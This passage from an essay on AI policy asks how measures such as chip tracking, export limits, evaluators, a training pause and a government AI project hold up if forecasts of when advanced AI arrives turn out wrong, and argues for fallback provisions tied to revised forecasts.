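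Tracking chips is most useful if AI comes in the next few years, while training it still takes enormous numbers of them. The usefulness of export limits depends even more on the date. They slow China down at first, but they also give it a reason to make its own chips, and if AI comes late, China will have enough time to do so. A government that enforces these limits should treat them as a way to gain time and plan how to use it.

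DeepMind's safeguards would still be useful if its timeline is wrong, as long as companies build AI in roughly the present way. Amodei's outside evaluators would be too, since knowing what is happening inside an AI company is useful at any time. OpenAI would have lost little by continuing the research its Superalignment team was set up to do, even if superintelligence were 30 years away.

A pause in training, by contrast, does the most good shortly before AI can automate its own research. If it comes five years too soon, it does much less, because it uses up political support and slows the systems that safety researchers need to study. Aschenbrenner's government project also depends on timing. If a country built one for 2028 and the emergency that justified it didn't come until 2045, it would have concentrated control over AI for 17 years without that emergency. For measures like these, a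 fallback provision would help far more than a better forecast.

The AI Futures Project comes closest to having a rule for what to do if its date is wrong, because it keeps revising its work in public. Hamamoto notes that the log of changes to *AI 2040* ran to late September, and that the group had already altered the sums that the American government pays its citizens in the story. The group also publishes new forecasts every few months, but no rule connects them to the plan. When the forecast for automated research moved to 2027, a year and a half before the deal that the plan relies on, the group called for a pause in a blog post. The plan could have prepared readers for this by saying that if the group's median forecast for automated research fell before 2029, the domestic rules should come first, without waiting for the election.
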